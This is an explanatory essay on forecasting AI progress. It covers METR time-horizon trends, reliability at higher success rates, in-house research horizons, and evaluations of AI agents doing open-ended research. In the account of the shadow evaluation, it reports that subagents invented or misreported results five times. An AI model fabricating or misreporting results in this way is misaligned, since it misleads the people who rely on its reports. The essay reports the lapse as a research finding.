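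Buyers face this choice with the leading models. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on nine. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. The paper recommends Claude Opus 5.5 to users who can make several attempts and check the results, and GPT-6 Astra to those who need a single attempt to be right.

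The calculation for Agent B assumes that its failures are independent, but real failures often aren't. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested smaller models on many variations of school mathematics problems and found that some problems were much more likely than others to cause errors. Retrying helps little with those problems. Having copies of a model check one another has a similar weakness. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together. If two such agents each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail on the same task could be much higher than the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

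An agent also can't safely repeat some actions. A programmer can discard bad code and ask for more, but a company can't easily take back a refund or advice that a customer has already followed. An agent could prepare several versions of such an action before anyone carries one out, but someone would still have to decide which version was right.

Narayanan's case against automation is therefore strongest for work that is hard to check and hard to undo. It is weaker for software and for the parts of AI research that a computer can score. On those tasks, a developer can run an unreliable agent many times and keep the best result.

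## Can the trend lines be extrapolated?

Forecasters can grant that today's agents are too unreliable or too narrow for most jobs, because their forecasts only need the trend to continue. If the tasks that AI can finish keep getting longer at the present rate, the weaknesses of 2026 may matter little by 2028. Narayanan objected to this kind of reasoning in 2024, before METR published the chart that forecasters now use most. AI has since improved faster than his essays suggested it would, but mainly on tasks whose results a computer can check.

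### Narayanan's arguments in 2024

In 2024 the argument was about scaling, which means increasing a model's size, training data and computing power. Researchers had found that language models improve in a very regular way as they are scaled up, and many people expected further scaling to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI."

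They argued that exponential trends, which everyone agrees must end eventually, can end without warning. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s because manufacturers decided that faster clocks cost too much and were mostly pointless, since the processor no longer limited a computer's overall performance. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, mainly because the market came to value fuel efficiency over speed. A plot of the earlier speeds would have shown no sign of either change.

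Forecasters therefore have to ask which input might run out, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to training data. Companies were already using all the readily available text, and even transcribing all of YouTube would have yielded much less than the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train Llama 3. Companies could always get more data, but it would become increasingly expensive.

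Narayanan and Kapoor also thought people were mistaking a trend in one measure for a trend in another. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, but users care about what the model can do, and no law predicts which abilities will appear at which size. They considered it unsettled whether models could do much beyond the tasks in their training data, and leaned toward thinking they couldn't. In a footnote, they allowed that new abilities would become predictable if someone found a measure that changed smoothly as models improved, but said finding one wasn't easy.

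Their last argument was about the people making the forecasts. In a December 2024 essay, Narayanan and colleagues wrote that until a month earlier, most industry insiders had expected bigger models to keep bringing gains. After news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models, many insiders suddenly changed their minds, including Ilya Sutskever, probably the best-known believer in scaling. The programmer Simon Willison, summarizing the essay that week, wrote that the new dominant story was that model scaling was dead (Willison 2024). Narayanan and his co-authors also didn't think insiders deserved extra trust for their technical knowledge, because, they wrote in AI Snake Oil, academia has just as much of it.

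### How the 2024 claims turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that progress might be about to stall was wrong. They hedged it, writing that developers might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. But they also read AI company leaders' more modest promises as a possible sign that further scaling would bring little improvement. Epoch AI found that progress clearly sped up on several measures at about the time developers released the first reasoning models that same year.

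Their doubt about whether models could go beyond their training data has held up less well. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

They were partly right about data. Companies turned from collecting more text to cleaning what they had, a shift Narayanan and his co-author had already noted in the June essay. They also named code as a field where a model might learn from its own attempts, as AlphaZero did with chess, although they expected such fields to be the exception. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers has since driven much of the progress in code and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and Epoch AI warns that progress on such tasks may not have sped up as much. This is the 2024 claim that has held up best, though the exceptions have mattered much more than the essay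 implied.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that AI researchers had been terrible at predicting how far each new approach would go. A survey from December 2024 supports them. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median date was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The researchers had expected too little of AI, so their poor record was no reason to expect even less. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result, and when he did so in July 2025, the critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy."

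The warning about insiders has a mixed record. In Todd's comparison, company leaders made the best forecasts of the past 18 months, although they were somewhat early. But the insiders who gave up on scaling in late 2024 seem to have been too pessimistic, so discounting their view would have been right. Todd lists pretraining, the stage in which bigger models had supposedly stopped helping, among four sources of progress that have all kept working.

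Two claims are hard to evaluate. Nobody has tested whether scaling alone would have led to AGI, because developers never relied on it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor thought market pressure would keep models small, but the leading companies no longer disclose how large their models are.

The point about curves is still correct because it contains no specific prediction, but that also makes it little help in deciding when to expect a halt. It was true in both 2020 and 2024, and people who expected the trend to stop because of it were wrong both times. A curve can't be used to tell whether an input will run out or whether developers will find a new one.

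### How METR measures the trend

METR published its first time-horizon chart in March 2025, after both essays. The chart is close to the smooth measure the footnote described, but it is also easy to read in the way Narayanan and Kapoor had criticized. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

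Each point on the chart plots one model's 50% time horizon against its release date. A task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another bug.

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it is

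h(m) = h(0) × 2^(m/d)

For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR compared this exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply. The exponential fitted much better. METR also considered a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, but rejected it because growth had shown no sign of slowing. However, METR acknowledges that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where it levels off.

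The data can reveal little about a ceiling. Suppose time horizons will eventually level off at 1,000 hours. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would then be only about 3% below the pure exponential, a gap far too small for METR's measurements to detect. METR and Narayanan agree on what the curve can show, but they differ over how much weight to give it when nobody has identified the input that will run out.

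### The November 2026 update

The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which METR published on November 20, 2026. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

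How far this takes AI in two years depends heavily on which trend one extends. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that from 2019 through 2025 horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, or roughly every seven months. Starting from 27 hours, and counting 40 hours to a working week, the two rates lead to very different places:

| Doubling time | November 2027 | November 2028 |
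|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About 270 hours (7 weeks) | About 2,700 hours (well over a working year) |
| 7 months | About 90 hours (2 weeks) | About 290 hours (7 weeks) |

Todd faced this choice in early 2025, when progress had recently sped up and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one. The faster pace continued, so his forecasts were too low. Extrapolating the new trend would have been more accurate, but he couldn't tell from the graph which trend to extrapolate.

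It can also be hard to tell how accurate a forecast was. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than double the previous best, and Cotra, who now works at METR, decided she had been much too conservative. But METR's November estimate of 27 hours falls well within her original range. METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so that estimate is not strictly comparable with the earlier numbers, and it is hard to say whether her forecast or her correction was closer.

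### How far to trust the measurements

METR had good reason to change the tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). The best models soon solved most of the suite. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was labeling every measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra adds that METR has only guessed how long a person would need for many of the longest tasks.

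Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, treating those times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it had, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real trend would be steeper than the measured one.

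The early part of the chart has a different problem. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so the chart probably overstates the progress that followed. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and horizons have continued to grow quickly since.

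The most important limit is that METR's standard tasks are self-contained, precisely specified and graded by a program. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole. It has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

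For the November update, METR tried some tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well, so performance on these tasks may be following a similar curve at a much earlier point, though nobody yet has enough measurements to plot it.

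### What a 27-hour horizon means at higher success rates

An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the 27-hour tasks it attempts. Most employers would want to know which tasks it can complete 80% or 99% of the time.

The simplest way to estimate this is to assume that the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success then halves with every 27 hours:

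p = 2^(−t/27), and so t = 27 × log₂(1/p)

For 80% success, t is 27 × 0.322, or about 9 hours. For 99% it is 27 × 0.0145 hours, or about 23 minutes.

Real agents do worse than the formula predicts. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50%, so the formula predicts 44 minutes at 80%. METR's figure was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out. The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, but later revised these estimates. From the first 50% estimate, the formula predicts over four and a half hours at 80%.

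The formula is too generous because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. As GPT-5's uneven results near its own horizon showed, they are not. Some short tasks defeat a model every time, so its success rate starts to fall early. METR's S-shaped curve allows for this. If the 27-hour model's curve were as steep as GPT-5's, its horizons would be:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve with GPT-5's steepness |
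|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | About 9 hours | About 5 hours |
| 99% | About 23 minutes | About 6 minutes |

If the curve were as steep as in the first Opus 4.6 estimates, the 80% figure would be only about two hours. The 99% row is illustrative because METR does not publish horizons at that level. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

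These figures make the 27 hours less impressive, but the trend could still hold. METR finds that its 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates and expects the same at higher reliability. If so, an agent that can do 23-minute tasks at 99% today could do 27-hour tasks at 99% after six more doublings, or just under two years at the current pace. Under the constant-failure formula, each additional nine (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes about another year. This is consistent with Rabanser and colleagues, who expect each nine to be about as hard to reach as the one before. The disagreement is about whether the doublings will continue that long.

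### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmark tasks may also be a poor stand-in for a company's own research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the two using figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In his comparison, the horizons that benchmarks imply at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply in-house horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

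The twelve-minute figure and OpenAI's September announcement can both be true, though they seem hard to reconcile. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent may complete some tasks that long without being 80% reliable on tasks of even half an hour.

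OpenAI's success rates vary widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. Without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. OpenAI's in-house horizon at a 50% success rate is therefore probably around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is much smaller at 50% than at 80%, so Naam's choice of success rate accounts for much of his headline number.

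The comparison has other weaknesses. Naam estimated his benchmark figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's measurements, which is the step from one measure to another that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about in 2024. For his largest ratios, 133 and 177, he used an estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September. METR later measured public models at 27 hours at 50% success, which suggests something like five to nine hours at 80%, so those two ratios are probably several times too high. The ratios of 33 and 41 imply six or seven hours on the benchmark side, which agrees well with METR's measurement.

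Even then, the two kinds of horizon measure different things. METR times people who are new to the project, and says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. A researcher who knows the company's code would finish sooner, so the same task would be rated as shorter if the company timed its own staff. METR's tasks also have a definite answer, whereas real research requests may be vague, and some may be impossible.

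Critics raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam. Such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests at every length cannot succeed, perhaps because the idea behind them is wrong. An agent must then succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under the constant-failure formula, if an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours on possible tasks, its 80% horizon would fall from about nine hours to less than two and a half, with no change in its ability.

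Much of the ratio of 33 probably reflects the difference between tidy tasks and real work, so it does not mean that METR's measurements are 33 times too high. That difference supports Narayanan's view of benchmarks, because an AI company that wants to automate its research has to automate the real work, including vague requests and those that lead nowhere.

Whether the 33-fold gap also undermines the forecasts depends on how fast the in-house horizon grows. The gap is about five doublings, so if in-house horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, real research would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half. A forecaster could correct for that by moving the dates later.

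Naam's more damaging claim is that in-house horizons are growing more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far less between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If this continues, the gap will keep widening, and shifting the forecasts back by a fixed amount won't correct them. But the evidence covers only four months at one company. OpenAI also said in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If those tasks are harder than earlier ones of the same length, the measured horizon will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

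The comparison largely leaves out Anthropic, which Naam says has not published data of the same quality. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If Anthropic's agents are well ahead of its rivals' on real research, the gap could be much smaller at Anthropic.

### Forecasts of scores and forecasts of effects

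The forecasts that Todd scored in October 2026 were about very different things, and how badly people underestimated progress depends on which ones are counted:

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
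| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effects on economic output and employment | Most forecasters, and Todd: no large effects by now | No large effects |

The largest errors were in forecasts of benchmark scores. Todd attributes some of his errors to misunderstanding how scores rise. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects 2% to become 4% should not expect 10% to become 12%. He says his forecasts were more accurate once he corrected this and accepted the faster trend.

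Todd was scoring his own forecasts along with other people's, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he may have been inclined to find the doubters wrong. But his figures are easy to check, and he reports several large misses of his own, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027.

Revenue is the most awkward result for Narayanan's side because it is not a test score. Customers are paying more for AI, and sooner, than superforecasters predicted. Even *AI 2027* forecast annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But revenue can grow very quickly while AI helps with only a small share of all work, as the 5.7% figure suggests. Of his forecasts, Todd thinks the one for revenue, a median of $225 billion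 by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not have shown how well models do a particular job. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, as described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had no obvious motive to make high scores on its own index look unimportant. However, the test covered only one small research organization, and a model can be valuable there without meeting the standard for an employee.

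Narayanan's theory makes its clearest prediction about economic output and employment, and so far both have behaved as he and Kapoor expected. This doesn't yet establish that he is right and the forecasters are wrong, because Todd, who expects much faster progress than Narayanan does, predicted the same thing for this period.

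## Can AI agents do open-ended research?

Forecasts of rapid self-improvement depend on AI agents doing the research that makes the next model better. Narayanan expects agents to improve quickly at the parts of research that a computer can check, and much more slowly at the parts that need judgment and creativity. In August 2026 his group reported that agents had answered neither of the two open-ended research questions it gave them. That autumn a newer model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

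### Two meanings of self-improvement

In the ICML keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan pointed out that a company could claim recursive self-improvement for two very different achievements. At one extreme, a language model suggests many small changes to a model's design or training data, software tests them all, and the company keeps the ones that help. He called this "glorified hyperparameter search," because researchers have long had programs that tune a model's settings automatically. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of human researchers, including the hundreds of thousands outside the company whose ideas also help improve AI.

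Narayanan thinks automated search could soon bring large gains in speed and efficiency, since a computer can measure both. But he called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task." Scientists don't understand human creativity well enough to test it clearly, so developers have no obvious way to score it in a model. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that they don't expect gains on narrow, measurable tasks to lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress.

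### Narayanan's hypotheses about creativity

The creativity Narayanan has in mind is the "Eureka moment," when a scientist finds a surprising connection between seemingly unrelated problems. In July 2026 he said language models "seem to be nowhere close to that," though he allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

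After reading the cognitive science literature, he offered some possible reasons. The most important is about representations, the forms in which a mind or a model encodes a problem. He thinks AI's representations have more or less caught up with people's for perception, but not for reasoning. Drawing on the AI researcher François Chollet, he suggested that people build their ideas from a few basic units of meaning. People's limited working memory may even help, because it forces them to find very compact descriptions.

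People can also improve their representation of a problem while they work on it. For example, someone may sleep on a problem and return with a better way to think about it. Narayanan said today's AI systems cannot do this. He had expected researchers in continual learning, who study how models can keep learning after training, to be working on this ability, but he found that they mostly try to stop models from forgetting facts and skills.

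He also thinks these weaknesses are easy to miss, because models are so good at retrieving stored patterns that they can do well in studies comparing their creativity with people's, even if they lack the abilities people rely on.

He told the audience that "these are all just hypotheses" and called for empirical tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment that fits the idea that models fail to improve with practice. Leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but got no better. The experiment covered only one game and doesn't establish that poor representations were the cause.

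### How a shadow evaluation works

Most tests of automated AI research use verifiable tasks, such as raising a small model's score through training. Someone has already chosen the goal, so these tests leave out the open-ended part of research.

Some developers instead submit AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. The Tokyo company Sakana AI entered three papers in a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider such results weak evidence because conference reviewing is erratic. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the results implied that a new round of reviewing would reject about half the accepted papers. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce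 only the successes.

A shadow evaluation avoids some of these problems. An agent works on the main question of a finished but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- The Personas paper, by a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether a chatbot's personality can be broken down into separate traits. The agent had to find a way to control the traits by changing the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
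- The TabPFN paper, from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. These models give no warning when new data differ so much from the old that their predictions become unreliable. The agent had to design an alarm that detects such changes but ignores harmless ones.

The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 ran in the OpenClaw scaffold for six days. It had $3,000 of API credit for its own use of the model, separate credit for GPU experiments, and web access. It could delegate work to subagents, one of which reviewed drafts of the paper, and send drafts to three outside AI review tools.

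People stepped in three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly.

### What the agents did well

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced full papers. The TabPFN agent also found and fixed a missing system directory that kept crashing four rented GPU machines. The agents needed human help with only one technical problem, the OpenClaw bug.

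This surprised the group's own collaborators. Twelve of them had made predictions before seeing any results, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve. Seven of the eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the logs. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

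The agents' first ideas were also good, and both sets of authors said these ideas resembled their own early approaches. The Personas agent produced a minor finding that interested its reviewer. Researchers already knew that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. The agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

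### Why the authors rejected both papers

The collaborators had given the agents a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. Neither paper came close:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

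After more than a hundred hours reading the logs, the group identified five kinds of failure.

1. The agents had poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. The Personas agent chose five traits by hand, including cheerfulness and verbosity, and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, objected that this could be circular, because the agent had also trained the model on text typical of each trait.
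2. They did not respond creatively to criticism. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents kept the same approach, added caveats and made smaller claims. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting."
3. They did not back out of dead ends. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it settled on a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind requested could exist. Viet Nguyen, its reviewer, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap."
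4. They managed their resources badly. Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.
5. They lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a limit of nine, which would have disqualified them from NeurIPS.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using the same time limit and API budget. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing. Its paper had no novel contribution, badly formatted figures and experiments too small to support firm conclusions. The agent did find a real dataset whose data had changed over time or between settings, whereas the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

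### How much the two failures can show

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. If an agent could write an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions, as the collaborators' median forecast implied, it would fail on both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The GPT-5.6 Sol run adds little evidence about the failure rate because it reused one of the questions. The logs are more informative than the number of failures because agents made similar mistakes on both questions and with both models.

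The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation, so they might have scored a good answer too low if it took a different approach. Africa said in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper," although he said he would not put this in a real review. However, the AI reviewers, which had no stake in the original papers, raised many of the same objections, so bias is unlikely to fully explain the rejections.

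It is also unclear how well a person would have done in six days, because the original authors worked for months and nobody gave another researcher the same question and deadline. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced longer papers with the same flaws, because the agents didn't use the resources they had. That is probably right for these agents, but without a human comparison the scores cannot show how far the agents are from a competent researcher with the same deadline.

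The scaffold is another possible explanation. The OpenClaw bug reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, erasing some of the agent's working context each time. Before the results came in, three of the twelve collaborators thought that if an agent failed to reach even a moderate standard, a better scaffold could fix the problem, and eight said maybe. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Nature, an outside expert made a similar criticism and suggested that stricter controls on the agent would solve some of the problems.

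The GPT-5.6 Sol run is evidence against this explanation, because that model ran in its native scaffold and made many of the same mistakes. The group had also asked Claude Fable 5 to study the logs of earlier trial runs and redesign the OpenClaw scaffold. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, much the same error the research agents made with their experiments.

Members of the core team were already known for thinking that self-improvement is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence soon. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. Some co-authors also dispute the description of the main failure, blaming an early commitment to one idea rather than a lack of creativity. The group published the reviews, the survey answers and the Personas run's logs, and invited people who disagree to join future studies.

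The result may also be out of date. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the group couldn't test the company's strongest model. The group planned further trials with newer models but doesn't seem to have published any by early December 2026.

### Independent tests on newer models

Epoch AI tried a different version of the same idea, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Agents must invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human method has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains.

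These are early results for a single invention, but the evaluation compares measured performance gains, so the low figure does not depend on a reviewer's taste. The agents did badly even though the gains were measurable, which is also a problem for a simple division between verifiable and unverifiable work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from the same month, reported a result much more favorable to AI. It defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It tested all but the choice of problems, using eight tasks such as selecting training data for a language model.

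To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model under test describe each experiment in words while a second agent wrote and ran the code. The 24 human experts worked the same way, after up to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one powerful GPU. At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

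Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that best attempt. If an expert needed all 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would typically reach it in about 17. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was clearly ahead, but by an uncertain margin.

The Princeton group's shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8, which was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts, so the model they tested had much weaker experimental judgment than the best one available two months later. Newer models also keep improving their solutions for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

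Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency in choosing experiments has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models have mainly become faster at reaching results that people could also reach.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted. Most adjusted a known method or combined several, and some changed part of a known method. None contained a component that was new to the literature. But neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this result is not evidence that AI is less creative than people. The tasks may have rewarded good combinations of existing methods.

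The models had one weakness that resembles the Princeton findings. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to measure how much results varied by chance, which the best human experts did before they trusted a small improvement.

### What happens without a score

TasteVal's main tasks give the researcher a reliable score after each experiment, but frontier research often doesn't provide one. In a second test, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. This setup comes closer to testing Narayanan's distinction directly.

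| Model | Efficiency with the score | Efficiency without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Both models lost at least half their efficiency, as Narayanan would expect, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with human experts understates how well the models did, because the experts had seen the scores.

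Narayanan also expects progress to be slower where success is hard to check, but the test does not support this. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, efficiency rose eightfold when the models had the score and about ninefold when they didn't. Four tasks and two models are too few to establish that the rates are equal. But if they are, a lack of clear scores would delay automated research by only a few months at the recent pace.

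However, even the harder version had a definite measure of success that the models could try to guess. Researchers choosing a new direction may have no such measure. METR's November test was more open in this respect, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### What the Riemann proof changes

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers but appear at irregular intervals. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. In the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 a tight limit on how far the true count can be from such an estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

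On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

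These results overturn Narayanan's suggestion that AI's mathematical successes were exceptions in narrow areas. They also make his "nowhere close" assessment look badly mistaken only four months later. Language models may still lack abilities that human mathematicians have, but Claude helped solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

Claude's share of the creative work is less certain. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge described guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In this account, a person helped to connect the ideas, and making such connections is what Narayanan means by creativity.

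The proof does not settle his hypotheses about representations either, because a system might find a proof without compact, humanlike ideas if it can search long enough and check its work. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop." The length would fit a system with less compact ideas than a mathematician's, but it is weak evidence because computer-checked proofs include steps that people omit.

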